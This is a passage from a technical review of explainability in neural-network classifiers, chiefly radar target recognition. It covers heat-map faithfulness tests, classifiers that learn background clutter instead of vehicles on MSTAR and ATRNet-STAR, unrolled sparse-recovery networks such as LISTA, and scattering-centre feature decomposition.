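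A highlighted patch in a heat map can be ambiguous. In a study of birdsong, *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025), Grad-CAM often highlighted the reverberation after the song ended for one of two classes of bird. The highlighting may have spilled over from the song because the map is coarse, or the network may have learned the echo of the places where those birds were recorded.

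*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares heat maps with experts' markings on 46 recordings of industrial sound. A close match shows that the map resembles what a listener notices, but the network may depend on something else. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) more directly tests what the network depends on, by altering one band of frequencies at a time in machine sounds and checking whether the output changes as the map predicts.

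*From Signals to Evidence* (2026) argues that sonar classifiers should produce structured descriptions of the evidence, because labels and scores alone do not identify the acoustic structures behind a decision. Such descriptions would be easier for an operator to use than a heat map but would need the same kind of test as heat maps.

### Testing the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two basic checks in 2018. One replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, and the other retrains the network on shuffled labels. If the heat map hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned. Bauer and colleagues quote the 2018 paper's conclusion that some widely used methods were independent of both the training data and the weights. A convincing outline of a tank might therefore come from the tank's edges in the image and reveal nothing about the network. A map that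 passes both checks can still be wrong, because it could change with the weights but highlight the wrong pixels each time.

Bright or distinctive features cause a related problem. *Feature salience* (2026) tests five methods on images with and without a watermark, and on darkened and brightened images. It concludes that the explanations are driven by how much a feature stands out, not by how useful it is for the task. The images were not radar, but a SAR chip contains many bright points from metal corners, and any method that multiplies by pixel value will tend to highlight them.

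Selbæk and Hammer tested explanations more strictly by building predictors from them. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to rebuild the model's outputs from it. They scored how well the rebuilt outputs matched the model's on new data, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Across 13 tabular datasets, curves made from Shapley values scored 0.80 and curves made from LIME scored 0.54. Much of LIME's shortfall came from the scale of its curves, because its score rose to 0.76 when the researchers used a fit to rescale each feature's curve. Shuffling the values within the curves brought every method's score below zero, which shows that the score depends on what an explanation contains.

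They also tested the measures that other researchers use to judge explanations. They damaged explanations by known amounts and recorded how often each measure gave the intact version the better score. Random guessing would pick the intact version half the time.

| Measure | Preferred the intact explanation |
|---|---:|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% |
| Match of rebuilt outputs | 96.7% |
| Maximum sensitivity to small input changes | 95.8% |
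| Infidelity | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 32.4% |

The Sandia results use the faithfulness measure at the top of this table and the Gini index, which is called sparseness here. The Gini index usually rated the damaged explanation higher. Noise can inflate the score of one random feature, which makes an explanation look more concentrated. The high concentration of the Sandia saliency maps is therefore no reason to trust them.

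Selbæk and Hammer obtained their results on tabular data, and their method would be difficult to apply to radar pixels because it needs one curve per feature, and the same pixel may show a turret in one image chip and grass in the next.

### From a region to a rule

A heat map that passes such tests can identify a suspicious region. If most of the score falls on the grass beside a tank, a developer has good reason to change the grass and run the network again, especially since region-level tests on MSTAR have shown that the background affects the predicted label.

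The heat map cannot show what rule the network uses to combine regions. The network in the earlier example gave a full score if it received either the vehicle or the shadow. A second network might require both and compute ReLU(v + s − 1). When both are visible, each network outputs 1, and both Shapley values and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero assign ½ to the vehicle and ½ to the shadow. The heat maps are therefore identical, but if a hillside hides the shadow, the first network still outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. A tester could distinguish these two networks by covering the shadow, but with many interacting regions there are soon too many combinations to try.

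Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, measured how much feature scores help someone recover a rule, using language models instead of sensor networks. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by following hidden decision trees, each using one to four of ten named fields. A larger language model then saw ten examples of a model's decisions and tried to predict others. When the small models gave no reasons, or had been trained to give false ones, adding gradient-based scores improved the predictions by only 3 to 5 percentage points. When the models had learned to state their real rule, asking them for it worked at least as well as any method that examined their internal workings.

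In this experiment, a tree that uses four fields has 15 tests, and the thresholds can differ from branch to branch. Perfect feature scores would show which four fields the tree uses but none of the thresholds. Similarly, a radar engineer whose heat map highlights a gun barrel would still have to vary the barrel's length, angle and brightness to find out which of them changes the label.

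## Radar networks that recognise the background instead of the vehicle

A network given MSTAR chips with a black square over every vehicle still classifies the vehicle correctly about three times in four, so it must be using the grass. A score of 99% on the full chips therefore does not show that a network recognises vehicles, and much of the radar evidence for the high performance of deep networks consists of such scores.

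### How the ground came to identify the vehicle

MSTAR covers three grasslands, but Liu and colleagues note that most of the public images come from one location. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) adds that all the images of a class often share the same background, so the training chips taken at 17 degrees and the test chips taken at 15 degrees can show a vehicle on the same patch of grass. Nobody has published the collection details that would explain exactly how this happened.

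The patches look alike to a person, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the height, density and water content of the plants all affect the echo. If the T-72 stood on damp grass and the bulldozer on dry grass, which usually reflects less, a network could tell them apart from the grass in one corner of the chip. It could learn to do this because gradient descent strengthens any pattern that lowers the training error, including patterns in the background.

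Li and colleagues measured one such pattern, the signal-to-clutter ratio in decibels:

SCR = 20 log₁₀(mean brightness of vehicle / mean brightness of clutter)

If the vehicle's pixels are on average four times as bright as the ground, the ratio between them is 12 decibels. This ratio differs between the ten MSTAR classes, and the differences are similar in the training and test chips. A network that has learned the usual ratio for each class can therefore use it on the test chips too.

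Researchers had noticed the problem before deep networks dominated the field. In *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR*, Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) tested simple classifiers, such as nearest-neighbour matching and support vector machines, and found that accuracy fell when they separated the vehicle from the clutter and shadow. They called this a hint that the classifiers relied on the background. It is only a hint, because the shadow is a legitimate clue and removing it could also lower accuracy. They recommended measuring vehicles at different locations so that the clutter in the test data would not match the training data. Shaya reports that Schumacher and Schiller presented evidence in 2005 that several methods scored high on MSTAR by exploiting identical clutter in the training and test sets.

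The fault is thus not peculiar to black boxes. A template matcher that compares whole chips also compares the grass.

### Blacking out parts of the test chips

*Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, 2020) tested a trained network that scored 98% on the standard MSTAR test. It used published outlines to divide every test chip into vehicle, shadow and clutter, then blacked out some of these areas. The table gives the overall accuracy and the results for an armoured carrier (BTR-70), an anti-aircraft gun (ZSU-234) and a howitzer (2S1).

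| Areas left visible | All ten classes | BTR-70 | ZSU-234 | 2S1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three | 98% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% | 29% | 4% | 5% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% | 98% | 72% | 97% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% | 5% | 99% | 4% |
| Vehicle | 34% | 6% | 99% | 3% |
| Shadow | 16% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Clutter | 23% | 70% | 4% | 8% |

On average, hiding the clutter hurt the network's performance almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but the effect varied widely between classes. The network could label most of the BTR-70 chips from the clutter alone, but very few from the vehicle alone. For the anti-aircraft gun, the vehicle was enough, while for the howitzer the network needed both the vehicle and the clutter.

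Belloni and colleagues also ran an occlusion test with a small black square. For the BTR-70 and the BRDM-2 scout car, covering part of the vehicle hurt recognition less than covering the ground beside it.

These results probably exaggerate how much the network depends on clutter. Its training data contained no vehicles surrounded by black, so some of the errors may come from the unfamiliar input. The network also labelled 97% of the ZIL-131 truck's chips correctly from clutter alone, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that this may be because it defaults to that label when uncertain.

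One proposed explanation for part of the networks' reliance on the background is that some clutter pixels contain information about the vehicle. Some of the radar wave bounces between the vehicle and the ground before it returns, and these delayed echoes appear beside the vehicle in the image. A network that uses them is still learning about the vehicle.

### Clutter's share in eight networks

Li and colleagues measured this reliance by calculating Shapley values for three regions, again vehicle, shadow and clutter. They filled absent regions with faint noise instead of black so that they would not look like shadow. To get each region's share, they divided its value by the sum of the absolute values of all three, then averaged the shares over five repeats.

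| Network | Weights and constants (millions) | Test accuracy | Clutter's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A-ConvNet | 0.30 | 95.70% | 35.91% |
| AM-CNN | 2.60 | 97.17% | 27.08% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.02 | 92.83% | 31.03% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.53 | 93.06% | 33.29% |
| MVGGNet | 16.81 | 95.83% | 34.21% |
| ResNet34 | 21.29 | 95.81% | 39.39% |
| ResNet50 | 23.53 | 98.00% | 37.80% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 27.83 | 98.19% | 49.69% |

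ConvNeXtTiny is the most accurate network and has the largest clutter share, which exceeds the vehicle's share of 27.35%. However, AM-CNN has the smallest clutter share and the third-highest accuracy. The rank correlation between clutter share and accuracy is 0.50, which could easily be chance with eight networks. Clutter share correlates more strongly with network size, at 0.74, but AM-CNN has almost nine times as many parameters as A-ConvNet and relies less on clutter.

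Size is also confounded with pretraining, because the three largest networks started from weights learned on photographs. Pretraining does not seem to have caused ConvNeXtTiny's reliance on clutter, since without it the network relied on clutter even more and scored only 55% on the test.

A-ConvNet's clutter share rose early in training, so the network learned differences between backgrounds from the start. For the four classes with the lowest signal-to-clutter ratios, the vehicle's Shapley value was negative, meaning that replacing the vehicle with noise would on balance have raised the score for the correct class.

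### Training on one part of the chip

Belloni and colleagues measured what one trained network used, whereas Shaya, in a preprint, examined how much class information each part of the chip contains. He is the preprint's only author, but he has published the code and averages every result over three training runs. He trained a separate network for each kind of input, so no network was tested on blacked-out areas without having been trained on them.

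On MSTAR, where chance accuracy is 10%, the network for full chips scored 99.1%. Accuracy was 74.9% with a 64 × 64 pixel square over the vehicle set to zero, and 98.5% with everything outside that square set to zero. Enlarging the zeroed square to 96 × 96 pixels left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, but accuracy was still 73.3%. Because the score changed so little with distance from the vehicle, echoes that bounced off the vehicle or the tip of a long shadow can hardly explain it.

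The input that kept only the square is weaker evidence that the vehicle alone is nearly sufficient for recognition, because the vehicle fills less than a quarter of the square and the rest is mostly grass and shadow. In *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that even cropping a chip to a quarter of its size does not remove the influence of clutter. Heiligers and Huizing provide better evidence. Shaya reports that they used outlines to isolate the vehicle and still obtained 97.2%.

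Shapley's rule can divide Shaya's MSTAR score between two "players", the vehicle and the background. Each player's value is the average of what it adds to chance and what it adds to the other player:

vehicle = ½[(98.5 − 10) + (99.1 − 74.9)] = 56.35 points

background = ½[(74.9 − 10) + (99.1 − 98.5)] = 32.75 points

Together they add up to the 89.1 points by which accuracy on the full chips exceeds chance. These figures come from separately trained networks, so the breakdown does not describe how any one network works. The background's 37% share is close to the clutter shares in the table above, but those are shares of a single network's class score, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

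Removing the background lowers the score by only 0.6 points, yet the background is credited with 32.75 points on the same data. These figures differ because the vehicle and the background carry overlapping information. The 0.6-point drop is useful for judging whether the network needs the background, while the 64.9 points by which the background alone beats chance are useful for judging whether it could produce a high score without the vehicle.

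Neither figure measures how much a network trained on full chips relies on the background. Swapping the clutter after training tests this directly. Shaya cites work by Geng et al. in which the swap lowered accuracy on MSTAR to between 50% and 60%.

### ATRNet-STAR and SARATR-X

Even with five scenes, Shaya's network learned to use the ground. On the standard 40-type test, it scored 63.3% with the vehicle removed, where chance is 2.5%. It scored 90.8% on full chips and 87.3% when given only the square around the vehicle. The full-chip score is below the 96.0% that Liu and colleagues report for a similar network, because Shaya used fewer training chips.

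The vehicles in this set are off-centre, so a network could have identified the class from the position of the black square. Shaya tested this by training a network on the position alone, and it reached only 5.2% accuracy. The random split is a likelier explanation, because it lets a network learn several backgrounds for each vehicle, all of which appear again in the test.

SARATR-X might have been expected to do better because it learned from radar images before it saw any labels. On full chips it matched Shaya's ConvNeXt network, which had started from photographs, with 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, it scored higher than ConvNeXt on both:

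| Test with vehicle removed | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt |
|---|---:|---:|
| MSTAR, 96-pixel square | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, 80-pixel square | 67.5% | 63.3% |

Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, but the experiment shows only that it can extract more class information from the background when given nothing else. He suggests a plausible reason, which he has not tested. SARATR-X was first trained to fill in hidden parts of radar images, which are mostly terrain, and a network trained this way learns a great deal about the texture of the ground.

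### When the scene changes

The background stops being useful when the test images come from different scenes. ATRNet-STAR's changed-scene setting trains networks on open ground and tests them in city, factory and woodland scenes. Shaya's network, which saw the full image chip, scored 96.8% on held-out chips from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new scenes. A network that saw only the square around the vehicle scored 30.8% on the new scenes.

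The last two columns below apply the two-player arithmetic to all three tests, in percentage points above chance.

| Test | Full chip | Background only | Vehicle only | Vehicle's value | Background's value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSTAR, standard | 99.1% | 74.9% | 98.5% | 56.35 | 32.75 |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 56.15 | 32.15 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 22.1 | −1.8 |

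The background's value becomes negative on new scenes. The background-only network scored 75.6% on the training scenes, but what it learned there was almost useless on new ones.

A network can classify vehicles more accurately when it has no information about the ground. Suppose a network separates vans from trucks by adding up points, where a positive total means a van. In the training scenes, a van's shape gives +2 and the gravel under it gives +3, while a truck's shape gives −2 and the soil under it gives −3. Every total is +5 or −5, and every label is right. At the factory, a van stands on concrete whose echo resembles that of the soil under the trucks. Its total is 2 − 3 = −1, so the network labels it a truck. Using the shape alone, the total would have been +2 and the label would have been correct.

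The ground can also prevent a network from learning the vehicle properly. If the points are log-odds, a total of +5 means a 99.3% probability of "van", and the slope of the loss is only 0.007. With the shape alone, the total is +2, the probability is 88% and the slope is 0.12, about 18 times as steep. Once the ground has made the training answers nearly certain, the remaining error is too small for gradient descent to improve the vehicle features much. Shaya retrained his network for each input, so his 8-point gain may combine this effect with the misleading points from the ground.

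Removing the background recovers only 8 of the 74 points lost in the move to new scenes. Some ground remains in the input because the square is 80 pixels wide, while the median box around a vehicle is 45. The vehicles also look different in the new scenes. Liu and colleagues report that shadows from buildings and roadside trees hide parts of a vehicle, and that echoes from woodland trees overlap it.

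SARATR-X does not solve the problem. In Shaya's tests, it scored 16.8% on full chips from the new scenes and 26.1% on the vehicle alone. Its full-chip score is lower than ConvNeXt's, but Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, so the ranking probably depends on training details.

### A trade-off measured on one test set

Restricting a network to the vehicle makes it slightly more explainable, because a person then knows that the label cannot depend on distant ground. The restriction lowers accuracy by 0.6 points on MSTAR but raises it by 8 points on ATRNet-STAR's new scenes, so whether there is a trade-off between explainability and accuracy depends on the test set.

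The same problem affects comparisons between black boxes and interpretable models. A decision tree that uses only the vehicle's length and height cannot use the grass, so on MSTAR it is at a disadvantage that would disappear at a new site. Traditional methods that work on whole chips can use the grass too, so it is hard to say whether the gap between them and the networks would widen or narrow there.

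Belloni and colleagues found a case where accuracy and explainability improved together. On MSTAR, a network trained on randomly shifted chips scored 98.17%, compared with 95.51% for one trained on the original chips. In a similar comparison on aligned chips, the areas that most influenced the stronger network's output were concentrated on recognisable parts, such as turrets and the bulldozer's cabin, while the weaker network sometimes relied more on the background. Belloni and colleagues judged explainability by looking at maps of these areas and did not test whether users understood the stronger network better.

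Viewing angle can mislead a network in a similar way. Shaya fixed the training data at 230 chips per vehicle type and varied the angles. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. He then trained networks at 15 degrees and tested them at 60. When no vehicle type had training chips at 60 degrees, accuracy was 22.4%. When thirty types had them and ten did not, accuracy on those ten fell to 9.0%, and the network labelled 89.5% of their chips as one of the other thirty types.

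Apparently the network had learned that a steep view means one of those thirty types. A user would see 68.6% accuracy on the thirty and might think the network worked reasonably well at that angle. As a safeguard, Shaya proposes that the system pass a chip to an analyst whenever a candidate type has no training chips near the viewing angle, which the radar operator always knows. An analyst can follow this rule without understanding the network's weights.

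### Remedies and what they achieve

Schumacher and Rosenbach asked for better data. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* describes a dataset that a group at Cranfield University built partly because some methods had done well on MSTAR with the targets hidden. It contains radar images of scale models of three vehicles, and Belloni and colleagues used different laboratory backgrounds for training and testing. Their network reached 92.47% accuracy, so a network can do well on backgrounds it has not seen, at least with three classes. The scale models were mostly plastic, which reflects radar differently from a real tank.

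Removing the background before classification reduces accuracy only slightly on MSTAR. Heiligers and Huizing's network scored 97.6% on whole chips, 0.4 points more than on the vehicle alone. But according to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), this kind of preprocessing is complicated and can lose details of the target. Outlining the vehicle precisely may also require a three-dimensional model of it, which an operator cannot supply before the vehicle is identified.

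Another approach is to change the ground during training so that it no longer predicts the class. Li and colleagues drew a new signal-to-clutter ratio for each chip at random, between 11 and 14 decibels, and multiplied the clutter by

α = 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20)

where SCR′ is the new ratio. A chip at 8 decibels that drew 12 would have its clutter dimmed to 63% of its former brightness. This reduced clutter's Shapley share, which supports the idea that brightness was one of the clues. The larger networks still relied heavily on clutter, probably because scaling leaves its texture intact. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* goes further by mixing in other clutter and training the network to represent the altered versions of a chip alike.

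HDANet, the network in the second paper by Li and colleagues, learns a mask that suppresses clutter in a hidden layer. Ordinary attention modules, which learn which areas to emphasise, are not a reliable way to do this. One that the researchers tested gave the background more weight than the vehicle, because on MSTAR the background helps. HDANet therefore trains with the loss

L = L_class + L_alignment + αL_segmentation + βL_sparse

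The alignment term trains the network to represent altered copies of a chip similarly, the segmentation term pushes the mask towards the vehicle, and the sparse term keeps the mask small. The reported results are strong under nine MSTAR conditions. However, the segmentation targets come from another trained network's heat maps, so errors in those maps can pass into the mask.

Shaya notes that the earlier studies of background bias all used MSTAR, where changing the background usually means editing an image. His 8-point gain comes from real new scenes, but more than two thirds of the labels are still wrong. He leaves gradually dimming the background and pasting vehicles onto other ground to later work. For now, he recommends publishing background-only and vehicle-only accuracy beside every headline score, which takes two extra training runs per setting.

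## Networks built around signal models and named features

Blacking out parts of an image chip shows which regions a network depends on, but not what it computes from them. A designer can fix part of that computation in advance by building the network from steps with a known purpose or by making it reach its decision through named features. Reported accuracy for several of these designs is close to that of the best black-box models. Their explainability is harder to check than their accuracy because training can change what these steps and features compute.

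### From an algorithm to a network

Many radar problems amount to finding a few reflectors from indirect measurements. Let y hold M measurements and x the unknown strengths at N candidate positions. Column j of the matrix A is the signal that a reflector of strength one at position j would produce. If most positions are empty, a good estimate of x minimises

½‖y − Ax‖² + λ‖x‖₁

The first term penalises a mismatch with the measurements. The second, λ times the sum of the absolute strengths, pushes most of the strengths to exactly zero.

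The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) repeats two operations. The slope of the first term is −Aᵀ(y − Ax), so a downhill step of size 1/L gives x + (1/L)Aᵀ(y − Ax), where L is large enough to prevent overshooting. Soft thresholding, written S, deals with the second term. It moves every entry towards zero by λ/L and stops at zero. Together they give

x ← S(x + (1/L)Aᵀ(y − Ax))

Multiplying out the bracket turns this into a network layer with two weight matrices:

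x ← S(W₁y + W₂x), where W₁ = Aᵀ/L and W₂ = I − AᵀA/L

W₁ is a bank of matched filters, one per position. W₂ corrects for overlap, since a reflector at one position also excites the filters for neighbouring positions.

Suppose two positions have expected signals of length one whose dot product is 0.6, and the only reflector is at position 1, with strength 1. With L = 2 and λ = 0.2, W₁y is (0.5, 0.3) and the threshold is 0.1. The off-diagonal entries of W₂ are −0.3, so each unit of strength at one position subtracts 0.3 from the other.

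| Step | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 0 |

An engineer can follow every number in the calculation. The false reflector at position 2 disappears at the seventh step, and the estimate for the true one settles at 0.8 instead of 1 because the penalty shrinks it.

Algorithm unrolling, also called deep unfolding, fixes the number of steps in an iterative algorithm, treats each step as a layer and learns some of the parameters by gradient descent. *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) introduced the idea with learned ISTA (LISTA), in which W₁, W₂ and the thresholds are learned. In the two-position example, a single layer would be enough if W₁ exactly undid the overlap, so that W₁A = I, and the threshold were zero, because the first step would give (1, 0).

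### What learning the matrices gains

Gregor and LeCun tested LISTA on 10 × 10 pixel patches of photographs, so their figures apply to radar only by analogy. They trained it to reproduce the exact solution for each patch, which a slower algorithm had computed. They compared it with FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, and with a trained one-layer network without W₂. The table gives the squared error relative to the exact solution.

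| Method | 100 unknowns | 400 unknowns |
|---|---:|---:|
| FISTA, 1 step | 21 | 22 |
| Plain one-layer network | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, 1 step | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, 3 steps | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| LISTA, 7 steps | 0.52 | 1.62 |

On problems with 100 unknowns, FISTA needed 18 steps to match one step of LISTA, and with 400 unknowns it needed 35. The plain network did worse because it cannot use one filter's response to suppress a similar filter's, as LISTA does through W₂. If two filters respond to the same edge, the plain network activates both. The comparison would be a stronger test if the plain network had also been deep.

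In a second experiment, Gregor and LeCun unrolled coordinate descent, a related algorithm that updates one entry at a time, and fed its output to a simple classifier of handwritten digits. After ten steps, the error rate was 2.32% for the learned version and 5.24% for the original algorithm. The original reached 2.15% when it ran until its answer stopped changing, which took about four times as long. Unrolling therefore saved computation with very little loss of accuracy compared with the full algorithm.

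LISTA is faster than ISTA because it only has to work for inputs like its training data, rather than for any input. If an engineer moves the antennas, LISTA needs retraining, while ISTA needs only the new matrix A. Running LISTA for more steps than it was trained for also may not improve the answer.

### What the free matrices still mean

ISTA's matrices are determined entirely by A, which radar engineers usually know from the antenna positions and the transmitted wave. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) explains that LISTA leaves its matrices free to be learned because its original task did not assume a known A. This freedom may be unnecessary in radar.

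Once W₁ and W₂ are free, each layer still filters the measurements, corrects its previous estimate and sets small entries to zero, but W₂ need not describe the real overlap between reflectors. *Deep Unfolding* (Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues, 2025) describes the remaining interpretability as structural. Each layer looks like a step towards solving some problem, but the problem may differ between layers.

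Whether an output keeps its meaning also depends on the training target. Gregor and LeCun's network had to reproduce a known solution, so entry 12 of its output kept its meaning. If the same network were part of a classifier trained only on vehicle labels, entry 12 could come to represent anything that helped predict the label. A designer can reduce this risk by also penalising errors in the estimates after each layer, which Shlezinger and colleagues list as an advantage of unrolled networks.

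Mathematics restores some of the lost meaning. Shlezinger and colleagues describe a proof, for noiseless signals, that if LISTA's estimates approach the true answer as layers are added, then under mild conditions

W₂ − (I − W₁A) → 0

and the thresholds also shrink to zero. In other words, W₂ must correct the overlap that W₁ leaves. A tester who knows A can compute the left-hand side for each layer and see how far the network has drifted from a recognisable algorithm. The result concerns the limit of many layers, though, so a good network with ten layers may still score badly on this test.

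A designer can instead impose the relation W₂ = I − W₁A from the start, which reduces the number of weights to learn. *Toeplitz-Hermitian ADMM-Net for DoA Estimation* (2025) puts the number of weights in a LISTA layer at about N² + NM, for N candidate directions and M antennas. With 181 directions and ten antennas, that is 34,571 per layer, so ten layers have more weights than A-ConvNet. Imposing the relation leaves only the 1,810 weights of W₁ in each layer. A further variant, ALISTA, computes W₁ from A in advance and learns only a step size and a threshold per layer, or twenty numbers for all ten layers.

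ALISTA's error shrinks by a constant factor per layer under reasonable conditions, and LISTA cannot improve on that type of convergence, so the readable network loses little in theory. Its smaller size should also reduce its need for data. Shlezinger and colleagues report a bound on the gap between training and test error that grows with √(P log K / D), for P learned parameters, K layers and D examples. Cutting the parameters per layer from 34,571 to 1,810 lowers the bound by a factor of about 4.4. However, such bounds can be far larger than the real gap. The convergence proofs also show only that good weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them.

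Another reason to use small networks in car radars is that the radar has to estimate directions separately for every combination of range and speed. *Circulant ADMM-Net for Fast High-resolution DoA Estimation* (2025) unrolls another algorithm for the same problem and makes its learned matrix circulant, so each row is the previous one shifted by one place. A 181 × 181 matrix of this kind has 181 free numbers instead of 32,761. A person could plot them as a single curve showing how an estimate in one direction affects its neighbours.

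### How much of the algorithm remains

Shlezinger and colleagues distinguish four ways to unroll an algorithm, which leave different amounts of it readable.

| What training sets | Example | What a person can still read |
|---|---|---|
| Step sizes | Steering a radio beam | Every step of the original algorithm |
| Matrices and thresholds | LISTA | The role of each layer |
| A correction to each step | Sharing power among transmitters | The original step and the size of the correction |
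| A small network in place of a step | DeepSIC | The estimates passed between steps |

The power-sharing network modifies an existing algorithm that computes a number w for each transmitter. Learned networks replace w with aw + b, which leaves w unchanged when a = 1 and b = 0. An engineer can therefore see from a and b when the network departs from the algorithm, but not why the learned networks produced those values.

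DeepSIC separates the symbols of several radio users who transmit at once. The algorithm it is based on estimates each user's symbol, subtracts the estimated interference from the others and repeats. That algorithm assumes that signals add linearly and noise is Gaussian. DeepSIC also repeats its estimates but replaces the subtraction with small trained networks, so it can work on channels where those assumptions fail. But engineers can no longer inspect how the interference is removed, and DeepSIC needs retraining or adaptation when the channel's statistics change. The beam-steering network, which learns only step sizes, often works with a different number of antennas without retraining.

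Some recent radar systems mix interpretable and opaque parts more freely. *Diffusion Meets Unrolling* (2026) reconstructs SAR images with a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by gradually removing noise. Unrolled ISTA steps guide the denoising, with learned step sizes and penalties that change as the noise falls. An engineer can inspect these steps, but the diffusion model still supplies much of the image and remains opaque.

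In *Algorithm Unrolling*, Monga, Li and Eldar (2019) present unrolled networks as a remedy for both opacity and the need for very large training sets. They consider these networks interpretable because the layers match steps of an algorithm. The match is almost exact for ALISTA and loose for DeepSIC, and it does not replace testing whether engineers can predict what the trained network will do.

### Reflectors with physical names

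An unrolled ISTA network ends with a list of reflectors, and a recognition system still has to turn them into a vehicle type. Radar physics can give each reflector more than a position and a strength. At high frequencies, a vehicle's echo is approximately the sum of echoes from a few separate places, called scattering centres. Leaving out a factor for gradual fading with angle, the echo at frequency f and viewing angle φ is

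E(f, φ) = Σ Aᵢ · (jf/f₀)^αᵢ · exp[j4πf(xᵢ cos φ + yᵢ sin φ)/c] · sinc[2πfLᵢ sin(φ − φᵢ)/c]

where c is the speed of light, f₀ is the radar's centre frequency and sinc(u) = sin(u)/u. Aᵢ is the strength of reflector i and (xᵢ, yᵢ) its position, which sets the phase. At 10 gigahertz, moving a reflector 7.5 millimetres towards the radar reverses the phase of its echo. Lᵢ is its length and φᵢ the angle it faces. A two-metre metal edge is bright only within about half a degree of that angle, which is one reason why bright points vanish as a vehicle turns.

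The exponent αᵢ describes how the echo changes with frequency. Together with the length, it indicates the reflector's shape:

| α | Point-like (L = 0) | Extended (L > 0) |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Three-sided corner | Two-sided corner |
| ½ | Top hat | Cylinder |
| 0 | Sphere | Edge seen broadside |
| −½ | – | Diffracting edge |
| −1 | Diffracting corner | – |

A system may locate a reflector correctly but give it the wrong shape, because different shapes can produce similar changes in echo strength across the radar's frequency band. A range resolution of 30 centimetres needs about half a gigahertz of bandwidth. Across such a band, from 9.75 to 10.25 gigahertz, the echo of a three-sided corner strengthens by 5.1% and that of a top hat by 2.5%. Noise or a neighbouring reflector can easily hide this small difference.

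Some older recognition systems used scattering centres without a deep network. Li and colleagues describe one that predicted the centres from an electromagnetic model of each vehicle and compared their positions and strengths with those of the points in the image. A person can follow that comparison, but the method needs an accurate model of every vehicle.

### Decomposing a network's features

*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* tries to keep a deep network's accuracy while making it reason with scattering centres. The method works as follows:

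1. A fitting program finds the scattering centres in an image and groups them by their properties, usually into six components. It redraws each component as a separate image.
2. An ordinary deep network computes features from the original image and from each component image.
3. The first stage of the decomposition peels approximate components off the original image's features, one after another. Training makes each resemble the features of its component image and also makes it differ between vehicle types.
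4. The second stage factorises the features X as U₁W₁V₁ᵀ, where W₁ is a smaller matrix. It then splits W₁ into layers, so that W₁ − W₂ is the first component, W₂ − W₃ the second, and so on.
5. A single layer of weights converts the result into class scores.

A person can read the weight of each component for each vehicle type, but not how pixels became the features named after the components, because the deep network in step 2 remains a black box. The grouping in step 1 can also mix shapes, because one of the two grouping methods does not follow the table of shapes. The researchers say that other meaningful components could replace the scattering centres.

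Step 3 creates a more serious problem. The researchers added training on the differences between vehicle types because scattering centres alone might not support accurate recognition. In their plots, the components' features separate the vehicle types better than the components do, so some of the useful information may have come from the deep network, even though it is labelled with a component's name.

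The method is highly accurate on the standard MSTAR test. The table compares it with the best competing result listed in the paper for each amount of training data.

| Training images per class | Two-stage method | Best competitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | 92.25% | 88.16% |
| 20 | 96.37% | 96.04% |
| 40 | 97.40% | 97.85% |
| 80 | 99.67% | 98.80% |
| About 220 or all | 99.96% | 99.96% |

The 99.96% accuracy with the most data corresponds to one error in 2,425 test chips. The competitor with the same score takes scattering centres as an input but has opaque hidden layers, so the decomposition does not measurably reduce accuracy on this test. But the training and test chips share backgrounds, so neither score shows that the networks recognise vehicles by their reflectors.

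The researchers also tested the method on three datasets of ships and aircraft, a broader evaluation than most. On OpenSARShip, with 200 training images for each of six kinds of ship, they report 85.14% accuracy, compared with 56.66% for the best competitor and 45.91% for the ordinary network ResNet-18. A 28-point gain from a constraint on the features would be surprising. Accuracy was also uneven across ship types, as the method recognised none of the 165 general cargo ships and only 31.4% of the fishing boats. The rate for fishing boats is exactly 31.40% at nine of the eleven training-set sizes, which is odd for a network trained afresh each time.

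The OpenSARShip comparison gave every method the same number of training images, but that does not guarantee that the methods were tuned equally well. In experiments by Melzer and colleagues, tuning alone changed one network's result by 75 points. The fairest test would train the same deep network with and without the decomposition, using the same search for settings. On the other two datasets, the method scored 78.21% for ships and 90.67% for aircraft, with no results from competing methods for comparison.

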